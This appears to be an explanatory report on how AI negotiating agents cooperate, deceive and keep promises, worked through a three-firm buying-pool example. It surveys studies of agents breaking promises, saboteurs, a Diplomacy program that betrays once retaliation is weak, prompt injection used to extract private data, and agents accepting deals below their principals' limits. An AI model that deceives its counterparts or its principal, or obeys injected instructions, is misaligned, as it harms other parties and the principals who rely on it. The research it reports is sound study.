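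No player in these games faced the same opponents again in a later game. Suppose they did, and the win rates stayed the same. A deceiver would win 3 more games per 162 than an agent that sought support. But if the other players then refused to negotiate with it in the next game, its win rate there would fall from 50 per 162 to about 20. A 10% chance of that refusal would cancel the gain.

People punish liars by rejecting their offers. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000), anonymous pairs played four games in which one person proposed a division of money and the other accepted or rejected it. After learning that a proposer had lied, responders rejected that person's offers more often than similar offers from truthful proposers or unexposed liars. Exposure had little effect on how the liars behaved afterwards. Proposers and responders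 both deceived more when their private information would never be revealed.

Agents may be slower to punish. In Shi and colleagues' ten-round games, GPT-5.2 kept breaking nearly all its announcements in Diner's Dilemma through the last round. In Volunteer's Dilemma, the share it broke rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth, perhaps because it had learned that another player would volunteer.

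A deceiver that keeps finding new partners could do even better. *CoopEval* (2026) found that showing language models a stranger's reputation sustained cooperation much less well than having them play the same partner repeatedly. The models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, but that most of the small open-weight models tested did not.

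Whether deception persists over repeated meetings therefore depends on who the other parties are and what they find out. A, B and C buy from the same supplier every year and have human managers who will remember a betrayal, so A's agent should expect deception to harm A more than it would in the conquest game.

### When one party wants no deal

Some parties are worse than unreliable because they gain if the talks fail. The supplier would be one if it had a secret ally in the buying pool. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six GPT-4 agents negotiating over a construction project such as an airport.

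The parties had to settle five issues, which allowed 720 possible deals. Each party had secret scores for the options and a minimum total score it would accept. One party led the project and proposed the final deal after 24 rounds. A deal succeeded if it met the minimum of at least five parties, including the leader and the party that provided the budget. Only 55 of the possible deals met this condition.

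In some games, the researchers told one party to be greedy and get as much as possible while still aiming for a deal. In others, one party was a saboteur that preferred no deal. The researchers suggested that it isolate another party by pushing for terms that the other party would oppose but others might support.

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two other models. The table gives the share of games that ended in a successful deal, with GPT-4's results taken from the original study.

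| Behaviour | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| The leader is greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| One ordinary party is greedy | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| A saboteur chooses its own target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| A saboteur has an assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

Only the greedy leader reduced agreement with each of the three models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say they confirmed the harm done by greed and sabotage, but in their results the saboteur never lowered the success rate, and with GPT-4o mini the rate rose. Each condition had about 20 games, so a difference of 10 percentage points is about two games. The researchers also found errors in the original scoring program that could have inflated the earlier success rates.

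A greedy leader does so much damage because it can veto any deal and writes the last proposal. A self-interested partner in that position may be a bigger problem than an outright enemy with one of six votes.

A saboteur can still hurt one party when the group reaches a deal. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' games, an assigned target got a lower score in the final deal. The attack worked best when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the leader and the budget holder, so that the three in effect formed a coalition. The reproduction also found lower scores for the target. A high rate of agreement in the group therefore doesn't protect A if A's agent is the target.

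A group's decision rule affects how much harm one hostile member can do. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams ranked items by their usefulness for survival, and a member told to push for the worst possible ranking did little damage. The teams tended to blend everyone's views, which diluted the influence of both the saboteur and any expert. A pool that needs every member's signature lacks this protection, because one member can block a decision by refusing to sign.

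Agents can also fail to agree when none of them is hostile. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number when none of them cared which. The agents did not reliably agree, and they agreed less often in larger groups and when the researchers added a few saboteurs.

### Finding the saboteur and still losing the deal

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, extended this kind of test to agents that meet repeatedly. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, and one of them was secretly trying to make every negotiation fail. A proposal needed four of the five votes, so the four honest agents could pass a deal without the saboteur only if they all agreed. Every game had at least one deal that met all four of their minimums.

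After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted each of the others. The researchers tried three scoring methods, including the beta reputation system, which counts good and bad conduct. By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments.

Knowing who the saboteur was did not lead to more deals. Agents reached significantly more agreements only when the researchers also told them how to use the scores in their proposals and votes. The effect was largest for Grok 4.1 Fast in games with one hard bargainer among the honest parties. These are its results with the beta reputation system:

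| What the honest agents received | Games with a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores | 35.5% |
| Trust scores and instructions | 68.5% |
| Random scores and instructions | 55.5% |
| The same score for everyone, and instructions | 49.0% |

When the researchers gave agents with instructions the scores that agents had formed without instructions, the agreement rate was 66.0%. The scores were the same, so nearly all of the improvement came from using them better. Some of the 23-point gain over agents without scores may not have come from identifying the saboteur. The rate also rose 10 points with random scores, though that rise could be chance.

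Instructions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much less, even though its best trust scores were the most accurate. In about 90% of its failures with trust scores in the games with two hard bargainers, one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected a proposal that all the honest parties could have accepted. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it almost never inferred that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur was bound to vote no.

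Suppose a party would get 67 without a deal, has an offer worth 77 and hopes for one worth 92. If its vote is decisive, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the 92 is above 40%, because the party risks losing 10 to gain 15. A saboteur lowers that chance, because any one of the other honest parties can then also block the better deal.

Low trust also led agents to reject good offers. When hard bargainers distrusted the proposer, they sometimes treated a deal above their minimum as a trick. Agreed deals were final in this game, so the proposer's honesty did not affect a deal's value. A's agent needs to know how far it can trust B before leaving the pool with B, because B could desert A later. It needs much less trust to accept a discount that the supplier has already paid.

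Two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, reached agreement in about 95% of games despite the saboteur, even without trust scores, so Sarker and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. But in 14.7% of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements, at least one party had accepted less than its minimum. When the same model answered without reasoning first, it reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% of those deals at least one party had accepted less than its minimum.

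A principal would rather have no deal than one below its minimum, but its agent can accept such a deal anyway. This also happens when only two agents negotiate. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a shopping agent that bought a phone for $900 when its user had hoped to spend $500.

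## What makes promises hold

A firm that expects to deal with its partners again has something to lose by deserting them. Suppose firm A saves 30 a year in the three-firm buying pool. This year the supplier offers A a one-off saving of 40 if it orders alone. If A accepts, B and C will buy as a pair from next year on and never let A back in.

Whether A gains depends on the weight it gives to next year's savings compared with this year's. This weight, written δ, is below 1 because the pool may not meet again and because money now is worth more than money later. Savings two years away count for δ², and so on. Staying is therefore worth

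30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ),

while deserting is worth 40. Staying pays if δ is at least 0.25, so even a firm that counted next year's savings at a third of their value would keep its word.

More generally, let s be what a firm saves each year by staying, g what it saves once by deserting, and r what it saves each year afterwards. Staying pays if

δ ≥ (g − s) / (g − r).

| Change to the example | Staying pays if δ is at least |
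|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| The supplier offers 60 instead of 40 | 0.50 |
| The supplier offers 120 | 0.75 |
| After deserting, A finds new partners and saves 20 a year | 0.50 |
| After deserting, A finds new partners and saves 30 a year | Staying never pays |

A deserter that finds equally good partners loses nothing, and it can find them easily where nobody knows its record.

A known end date also weakens the promise. In the pool's last year, A has no future years in the pool to lose, so it takes the 40. If all three firms expect the pool to collapse that year whatever they do, they also have nothing to lose by deserting the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A contract that renews automatically avoids this problem until somebody gives notice.

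Mukobi and colleagues found a related problem in a simplified version of Welfare Diplomacy, their variant that rewards disarmament. With six or more players, everyone can safely agree to disarm in almost any year, because the other players can retaliate against anyone who cheats. The exception is two years before the game ends, when a cheat has time to seize enough undefended centres to profit but the others have too little time to retaliate.

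The calculation for the pool also assumes that B and C carry out the punishment. Shutting A out costs them nothing, since a pair saves 60 and each firm still gets 30. But if A and B both took the supplier's offer, C could punish them only by buying alone and saving nothing.

### Sanctions among Diplomacy programs

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested punishment in full games of Diplomacy (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). They started with programs that played without exchanging messages and gave them two formal ways to make agreements about the next turn.

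Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible deal was a peace in which neither side could attack the other's units, enter its supply centres or help anyone else do so. The deal applied if both sides proposed it. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each program could propose an exact set of moves to every other player, then had to choose a single deal from those it had proposed or received. A deal counted only if both sides chose it, so a program that offered selfish terms was likely to lose its partner to another player.

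The programs judged a possible deal by simulating the next turn with and without it. Under Propose-Choose, they scored each deal by multiplying the two sides' gains compared with no deal. A deal that raises each side's chance of winning by 3 percentage points scores 9, so it beats one that raises one side's chance by 6 points and the other's by 1, which scores 6. This rule, the Nash bargaining solution, favours deals that the other side has a reason to accept.

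When agreements were binding, programs that negotiated won up to 2.5 times as often as silent ones under Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal.

The researchers then let some programs break their agreements. The simplest kind ignored its agreements when choosing moves. Another kind, the conditional deviator, worked out its best move assuming its partner would keep the deal, and broke the deal whenever it expected to gain. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their word.

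Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. A shunning program refused all further deals with a player that had broken one with it. A sanctioning program went further and, for the rest of the game, chose moves to maximise

V_i − V_j,

where V_i is its own chance of winning and V_j is the deviator's. Shunning reduced the deviators' advantage but did not always remove it. Sanctions worked better, and where sanctioning programs were in the majority, conditional deviators won much less often than they did.

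The next deviator kept every agreement until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. The researchers tuned both thresholds so that it would win as often as possible against six sanctioning programs.

This learned deviator kept at least 99.7% of its agreements under either protocol. Under Mutual Proposal, it first broke an agreement on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, compared with an even share of 14%. The betrayals may not have caused all those wins, because it waited until its opponents were weak. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than a sanctioning program, or roughly one extra win in 400 games. Even that may be partly luck, because the researchers picked the best of several settings.

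Sanctions therefore made the programs' agreements almost entirely reliable, but a program's near-perfect record was of little use in predicting what it would do at the decisive moment. A's agent should watch for better offers to B and for a time when A and C could no longer hurt B by retaliating.

Punishment requires a sacrifice from the punisher. A sanctioning program would make a move that cut its own chance of winning by 2 percentage points if the move cut the deviator's by 3. The other players benefit without sacrificing anything. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) call such punishment a form of altruism and warn that persistent punishment can harm the punisher's own interests. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of sanctioning programs is only nearly stable, because its members have some incentive to stop punishing when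 it would hurt them.

### Accidents and excuses

The Diplomacy programs could always tell whether somebody had broken a deal, and nobody broke one by mistake. In the buying pool, B's order might fail to arrive because of a software fault. Shutting B out in response would end a useful alliance over an accident, but accepting every excuse would let B desert whenever it likes.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested whether messages help. Copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. One time in ten, the software reversed a player's choice, and the other player could not tell. The prompts made some agents neutral, some benevolent and some deceptive.

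Messages made neutral agents more forgiving. After both players had defected, the chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation was 9% without messages and 22% with them. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, each responding to the other's last move, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating. In a game with messages, two agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, agreed to start fresh, and both cooperated in round 18.

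The rise from 9% to 22% covers every kind of breakdown, including those that began with a deliberate defection, so it does not measure repair after accidents alone. Talking also did not produce much cooperation overall. Even the benevolent agents, which never lied, chose to cooperate in only about a third of rounds when they could send messages.

Deceptive agents used the same messages as cover and broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game this earned them little, because their partners stopped cooperating. A deceptive agent paired with a neutral one averaged 1.69 a round and its partner averaged 1.55, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each.

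Deception paid much better in a four-player game where agents had to clean up a shared resource. Each agent either harvested apples for itself or removed waste that would otherwise destroy everyone's harvest. These are the average earnings per round when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones:

| | Deceptive agent | Each benevolent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 3.76 | 2.14 |
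| With messages | 7.13 | 1.38 |

In 43% of the rounds when the deceptive agent harvested, it had promised to clean. The others could see what it had done, but they could not exclude it from the harvest, and they would have hurt themselves too if they had stopped cleaning.

The buying pool is closer to the two-player game, since B and C can leave A out of their next order. Lobbying for a lower import duty would be closer to the four-player game, since a firm that never paid its share would still benefit.

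An agent can also check excuses by counting them. If honest partners have an accident one time in ten, three or more accidents in ten rounds will happen about 7% of the time, and five or more about once in 600. A's agent can forgive B's first failed order at little risk, but by the fifth in ten rounds it should stop accepting accidents as the explanation.

### Repetition, records, mediators and contracts

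*CoopEval* compared four ways of supporting cooperation among language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The six agents ran on models released between 2024 and 2025, and each was told to maximise its own points.

With repetition, the agents met the same partner again and saw what it had done in the last three rounds. With reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

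A mediator is a third party to which players can delegate their decisions. It publishes its plan in advance, such as "cooperate for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise defect for those who did." Delegating is safe under this plan because the mediator will not cooperate with anyone who stayed out.

A contract imposed payments that depended on what the players did. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, the defector is left with 1 and the cooperator has 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

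The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In these results, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

| Method | Average score | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | Not measured |
| New partners, with their partners' records too | 0.23 | Not measured |
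| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to models that earned more. Selfish competition between models eroded cooperation when no method supported it, but strengthened cooperation when one did.

Cooperation fell by almost half when partners changed, even though the agents could see each new partner's record. These models did not favour recent cooperators over newcomers, so a good record did little for the agent that had it. A good record could have been just as valuable with new partners if they had rewarded it. The incentives do not explain the drop, because the repeated-play condition for the prisoner's dilemma requires a δ of at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5, and the researchers set it at 0.8.

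This is a reason for a delegated agent to prefer partners it will meet again. It also should not assume that a good reputation will win over a stranger's agent, at least if that agent runs on a model like these.

Contracts probably did best because they leave agents little to work out. Once the payments are in place, an agent only has to see that cooperating earns more, whereas an agent reading another's record has to guess how a stranger will interpret its own record. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because the two weakest models often failed to use them. However, mediation was the most effective of five methods in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on scenarios such as arms races.

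### Who enforces the contract

In *CoopEval*, software made every payment automatically. Without automatic payments, language models treat even a detailed contract much like any other promise. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents broke their contracts when it suited them. Prompts that forbade breaches, or gave the agents incentives based on repetition, made breaches less common but often substantially reduced what the agents achieved.

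*Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that operators often create an agent for one task and then discard it, so punishing the agent for a broken promise has no effect. Sanctions have to fall on its principal, so the other parties need to know who the principal is.

With a deposit, nobody has to collect a penalty later. If A can gain 10 by deserting the pool, a deposit of more than 10 makes deserting unprofitable, as long as A is certain to lose it if it deserts. If C could prove a breach only half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 20. Whoever holds the money needs a reliable way to establish what happened, particularly if a forfeited deposit goes to C, which would then profit from a false accusation.

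Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared ways of writing an agreement so that software can enforce it. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares, and each needed chips the other held. One kind of contract listed the squares on which one player had to pay for the other, so the program only had to check whether a player was moving onto a listed square. A player that could not pay scored zero. Another kind left the agreement in ordinary language, and a separate language model reread the whole negotiation each turn to decide whether a move was covered. The researchers conclude that contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does.

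A list of squares is easy to check but covers only what the parties thought of. A judge can handle cases they didn't foresee but may misread the agreement. In the buying pool, a program could check a promise to "order 500 units by 1 March", but a promise to "negotiate in good faith" would need a judge.

An agent that faces a penalty can still choose to break its promise and accept the penalty. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system that prevents the breach. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract lists. Each time it uses a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

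In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock enforces these limits and holds a €300 fee. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no qualifying rating. It also refuses to send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email. It releases the fee once the agent proves that the hotel bookings are complete and the visa granted, and refunds the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass.

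The family does not have to trust the agency's agent, but both sides still have to verify that the Airlock is running the published software, which special hardware can certify, and that the tools' descriptions are accurate. They also have to agree on how to settle questions of judgment. Here, a particular language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and its rating counts as the truth.

The Airlock would be less effective at holding a buying pool together. It could stop A's agent from ordering outside the joint contract, but it could not stop A's managers from phoning the supplier. Binding A itself would require a deposit, a court to enforce the contract, or control over A's ability to pay.

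Some mediators need no power over the parties. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two firms choosing a format for their agents' negotiations. One firm gets 5 from free text and 3 from a structured format, the other gets the reverse, and both lose 2 if their choices differ. A mediator can flip a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both. Neither firm gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average. The firms only need to verify that the coin is fair. The same mediator could not stop A from accepting the supplier's 40, because A would gain by ignoring its advice.

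### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two parties can cooperate in a single meeting, with no court or deposit, if each can read the other's program. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines the game, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses whether to cooperate. The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

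The simplest cooperative program, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, neither gains by changing their program, because the other player's program would then defect.

CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two versions defect against each other. A more flexible program, FairBot, looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

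Löb's theorem, a result in logic, keeps two FairBots from waiting for each other forever like the three honest firms that never signed. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

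Other programs simulate their opponent instead of looking for a proof. Such a program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. The simulated opponent may run a simulation of its own, but the 5% chance ends the chain after about 20 steps on average. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. The number of simulations then almost doubles at every step, so three buyers couldn't use the method without changes.

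Each party must verify that the code it reads is complete and is the code that will run. For a language-model agent, this includes the model, its instructions and any tools it can use. Disclosing all of this would reveal the agent's mandate, including the lowest price its principal would accept. Also, nobody can derive exact proofs about a large language model's choices. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead has language models read the other side's code and judge what it is likely to do. This is more practical, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate, which misleading code might distort.

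### Threats and bad bargains

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Suppose B and C sign an enforceable contract to buy as a pair unless A joins them for a share of only 5. If A refuses, it saves nothing, while B and C get 30 each, as they did in the even split. If A accepts, B and C share the other 85. Without the contract, A could break up the pair by offering C 43 of the 60 that A and C would save together, but the contract prevents C from accepting.

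Program equilibrium does not rule this out, because it can support any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone, according to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017). A could secure nothing alone, so a share of 5 qualifies. *CoopEval* adds that everyone defecting remains a possible equilibrium under all four of its methods, and that agents may use such methods to collude against outsiders.

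One reply is to enforce only contracts that every party has accepted, as *CoopEval* did. This stops a party from binding itself alone to a threat, but it doesn't stop B and C, who both agreed to theirs. Requiring A's consent as well would protect A, but giving every affected outsider a veto would also block many ordinary exclusive deals.

A can protect itself by agreeing early with C that neither will join a pact that excludes the other. C then cannot sign B's contract without breaking that promise. Answering with a threat of its own is riskier for A. If A has bound itself to refuse anything less than 30, and B and C have bound themselves to offer no more than 5, A buys alone and the three firms lose 30 in combined savings.

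An enforceable contract can also hold a principal to a bad deal that its agent accepted. Under *CoopEval*'s contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, so part of its score must have come at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56, though with a wide margin of error, and *CoopEval* describes it as sometimes overly nice. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms. They suggest that parties reuse reviewed templates for common terms, and their travel contract expires after 30 days.

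A contract can set an exit fee as well as an expiry date. Suppose A must pay C 10 to leave the pool. This cancels A's gain from the supplier's offer of 40, but not from an offer of 60. A fee of 30 would keep A in the pool for any offer up to 60, and would fully compensate C if A's departure left C alone. But if A's managers cancelled the product that uses the part, A would have to pay 30 to leave a pool that was now worth nothing to it. The principal should therefore use the mandate to limit how long the agent may bind it and how large an exit fee the agent may accept.

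## Keeping the agent loyal to its principal

A firm can cap exit fees in one line of a mandate, but specifying whose side the agent should take is harder because the answer can change during the negotiation.

Suppose firm A tells its agent only to save as much as possible on parts this year. The agent would then have to take any offer from the supplier that beat the buying pool, whatever A had promised B and C. To keep such choices for itself, A has to settle more in advance:

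| Matter | What A might write | When the agent must ask A |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Save on parts this year, and stay on terms to buy with B and C next year | The two aims conflict |
| Concessions | Accept any share of 25 or more, and reveal neither this minimum nor A's costs | The best share on offer is below 25 |
| Promises | Order up to 500 units by 1 March | Someone wants exclusivity, an exit fee above 10 or a term beyond this year |
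| Parties | Deal with B, C and the supplier, but not with firm D, which is suing A | A new firm wants to join |
| Changing sides | Stay in the pool while it lasts | An offer requires A to leave the pool or shut out a member |
| Expiry | 1 March | A takeover, a cancelled product or a dispute with a partner comes first |

The ban on dealing with D has to cover groups that include D as well as direct talks. If B brings D into the pool, A's agent will be making promises to D without having approached it.

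The agent should refer a change of side back to A, because A bears the consequences and its managers may know things about the supplier that the agents don't. If the supplier gives the agent one hour to switch and nobody at A answers, the agent should normally stay on its current side. A may miss a saving of 10, but it won't have broken any promises. A can also tell the supplier at the start that its agent can't agree to exclusivity, so that the supplier gains little by setting a short deadline.

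### Instructions that have gone out of date

Suppose A's managers agree to develop a new part with the supplier, and nobody tells the agent. The agent follows its mandate exactly and keeps urging B and C to hold out against the supplier, which damages a relationship that A now values more than the discount.

The agent may first hear of the project from the supplier, which would have a reason to mention the project even if it did not exist. The agent should therefore report the news to A and wait for an answer. Other parties' agents may also try to give it hidden instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. One agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a message in the hope that the other side's model would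 obey it. A's agent should accept changes to its mandate only through a channel that no other party can write to.

The agent should check its instructions more often when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose A's loyalties have a 2% chance of changing each week, backing the wrong side would do A 30 units of harm, and interrupting a manager would do 1 unit through lost time and delay. One week after A last confirmed the mandate, acting without asking has an expected harm of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 units, so the agent should go ahead. After two weeks, the chance of a change is about 4% and the expected harm is about 1.2 units, so it should ask. If a mistake would do only 5 units of harm, the agent could go eleven weeks without asking.

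A fixed schedule of check-ins would therefore interrupt A too often over small steps and too seldom over large ones. The agent should also check in immediately after some events, such as a change in A's ownership.

When new instructions arrive, the agent has to check them against its record of unfulfilled promises, because A's new friendship with the supplier does not cancel what A owes C.

### Does the agent's promise bind the principal?

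For human agents, common-law courts distinguish two kinds of authority. Agents have actual authority to do what the principal has told them to do, or what they can reasonably infer the principal wants. They have apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct give an outsider good reason to believe they may act, even if the principal has privately forbidden the act. Either kind normally binds the principal.

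Suppose A's buyer is allowed to order at most 500 units but promises C an order of 800. If A has presented the buyer as its purchasing manager and has honoured orders of that size before, A will probably have to honour this one, unless C knew about the limit. The buyer's own assurance that 800 is fine would not create apparent authority, because the impression of authority has to come from A.

The outcome is less clear when the buyer is a program. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), explains that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the promise of 800 units could be A's own, like an order A had sent through a web form, and the private limit might protect A even less than it would with a human buyer. A court might instead borrow the idea of apparent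 authority and ask what C had reason to believe.

It is also not settled who pays if the agent makes a mistake. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* (2026), from the legal trade press, suggests it could be the organisation that deployed the agent, the AI provider or the person who wrote its instructions. A firm can usually claim compensation from an employee or broker who exceeded their authority, but an AI agent has no money to compensate it with. Developers are also unsure of their own liability. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes Anthropic's possible exposure as vast and unknown.

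A can reduce the uncertainty by showing C the limit before C relies on anything. This is difficult at present because an agent usually logs in with its user's credentials, so the other party sees it as the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues want agents to carry separate credentials that identify the user, the company running the agent and what the agent has permission to do. These would expire quickly, and the user could withdraw them at any time, which would also help with outdated mandates. A would need to choose what to disclose. C should see that orders above 500 units need A's approval, but not that A would accept a share of 25.

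### Adviser, coach or delegate

Requiring approval can prevent bad promises, but people may also use it to block good deals. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. Players took turns to offer a swap, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. Each player made three offers per game.

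Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate chose and made a move, and the player could read its reasons but could not stop it. Players could also decline help on any turn.

The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained, and later asked people which kind of help they would choose for another game.

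| Help available | Share of possible gains | People who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21.4% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19.3% |

The evidence for the delegate's advantage is suggestive. A gap this large over unaided groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but the researchers compared three kinds of help, and correcting for this raises the figure to 10%. The unaided groups also came from an earlier experiment with 72 people. Another reason for caution is that groups with delegates achieved 62.1%, while groups made up entirely of AI players achieved only 59.5% in simulations, even though people used the delegate for only about half of their offers. Either people and agents trade better together, or luck inflated the result for groups with delegates.

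Zhu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the gain. People who trade unaided tend to make cautious offers that look fair, such as one chip for one chip. The delegate proposed larger, lopsided trades that were worth more to both sides. The adviser ran on the same model, but people sent its recommended offers unchanged only 71% of the time. With the coach, they kept their own first draft 70% of the time. People did not use the delegate more often than the adviser, so it seems to have done better because nobody could edit its offers.

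It is less clear that the delegate helped its own user most. Players who used it for at least one offer averaged 20.1% of the group's possible gains, while players in the same games who never used it averaged 21.8%. Unaided people in the earlier experiment averaged 17.9%. Zhu and colleagues attribute almost half of the total improvement to the better offers that non-users received. Players chose whether to use the delegate, so the non-users may simply have been better traders. That cannot fully explain their higher gains, since players who ignored the adviser did slightly worse than unaided people. But none of these individual differences is statistically significant after correction.

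A principal can be content with an agent that also benefits others, provided the principal does better than it would have alone. In a buying pool, though, those others include competitors, and A may care how its gains compare with theirs.

People who preferred the adviser often mentioned control. One liked its help in complicated positions because "I still have full control". The researchers had deliberately not told anyone how well the agent played, so reluctance to hand over the game was reasonable. They suggest giving the user a short time to veto a delegate's move, which might make people more willing to use one.

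The results give A a reason to let the agent make routine offers without editing each one. They don't justify giving up approval over exclusivity or a change of sides, because the traders could not talk, made no promises and had no later dealings with each other to protect.

### Asking an agent to cheat

Delegation lets a principal profit from a lie that it never had to tell. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. People privately watched ten rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for every point they reported, so a cheat would report ten sixes. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do so, using one of three methods to instruct it:

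| Who reported, and how | Honest people |
|---|---|
| The person | About 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the person chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did so were about as dishonest as in the first.

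The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. If everyone had set the dial at random, about 14% would have counted as honest. Köbis and colleagues also compared the average rolls reported, which do not depend on that cut-off, and their main findings held. People do seem to cheat more when they can ask for a result and leave the method to the machine. The researchers' explanation is that a vague goal lets people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

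"Get us the best price you can" is a vague goal of the same kind. If A wants an honest agent, it should state in the mandate which false statements the agent may not make, so that a manager who wants the agent to lie has to ask for it in writing.

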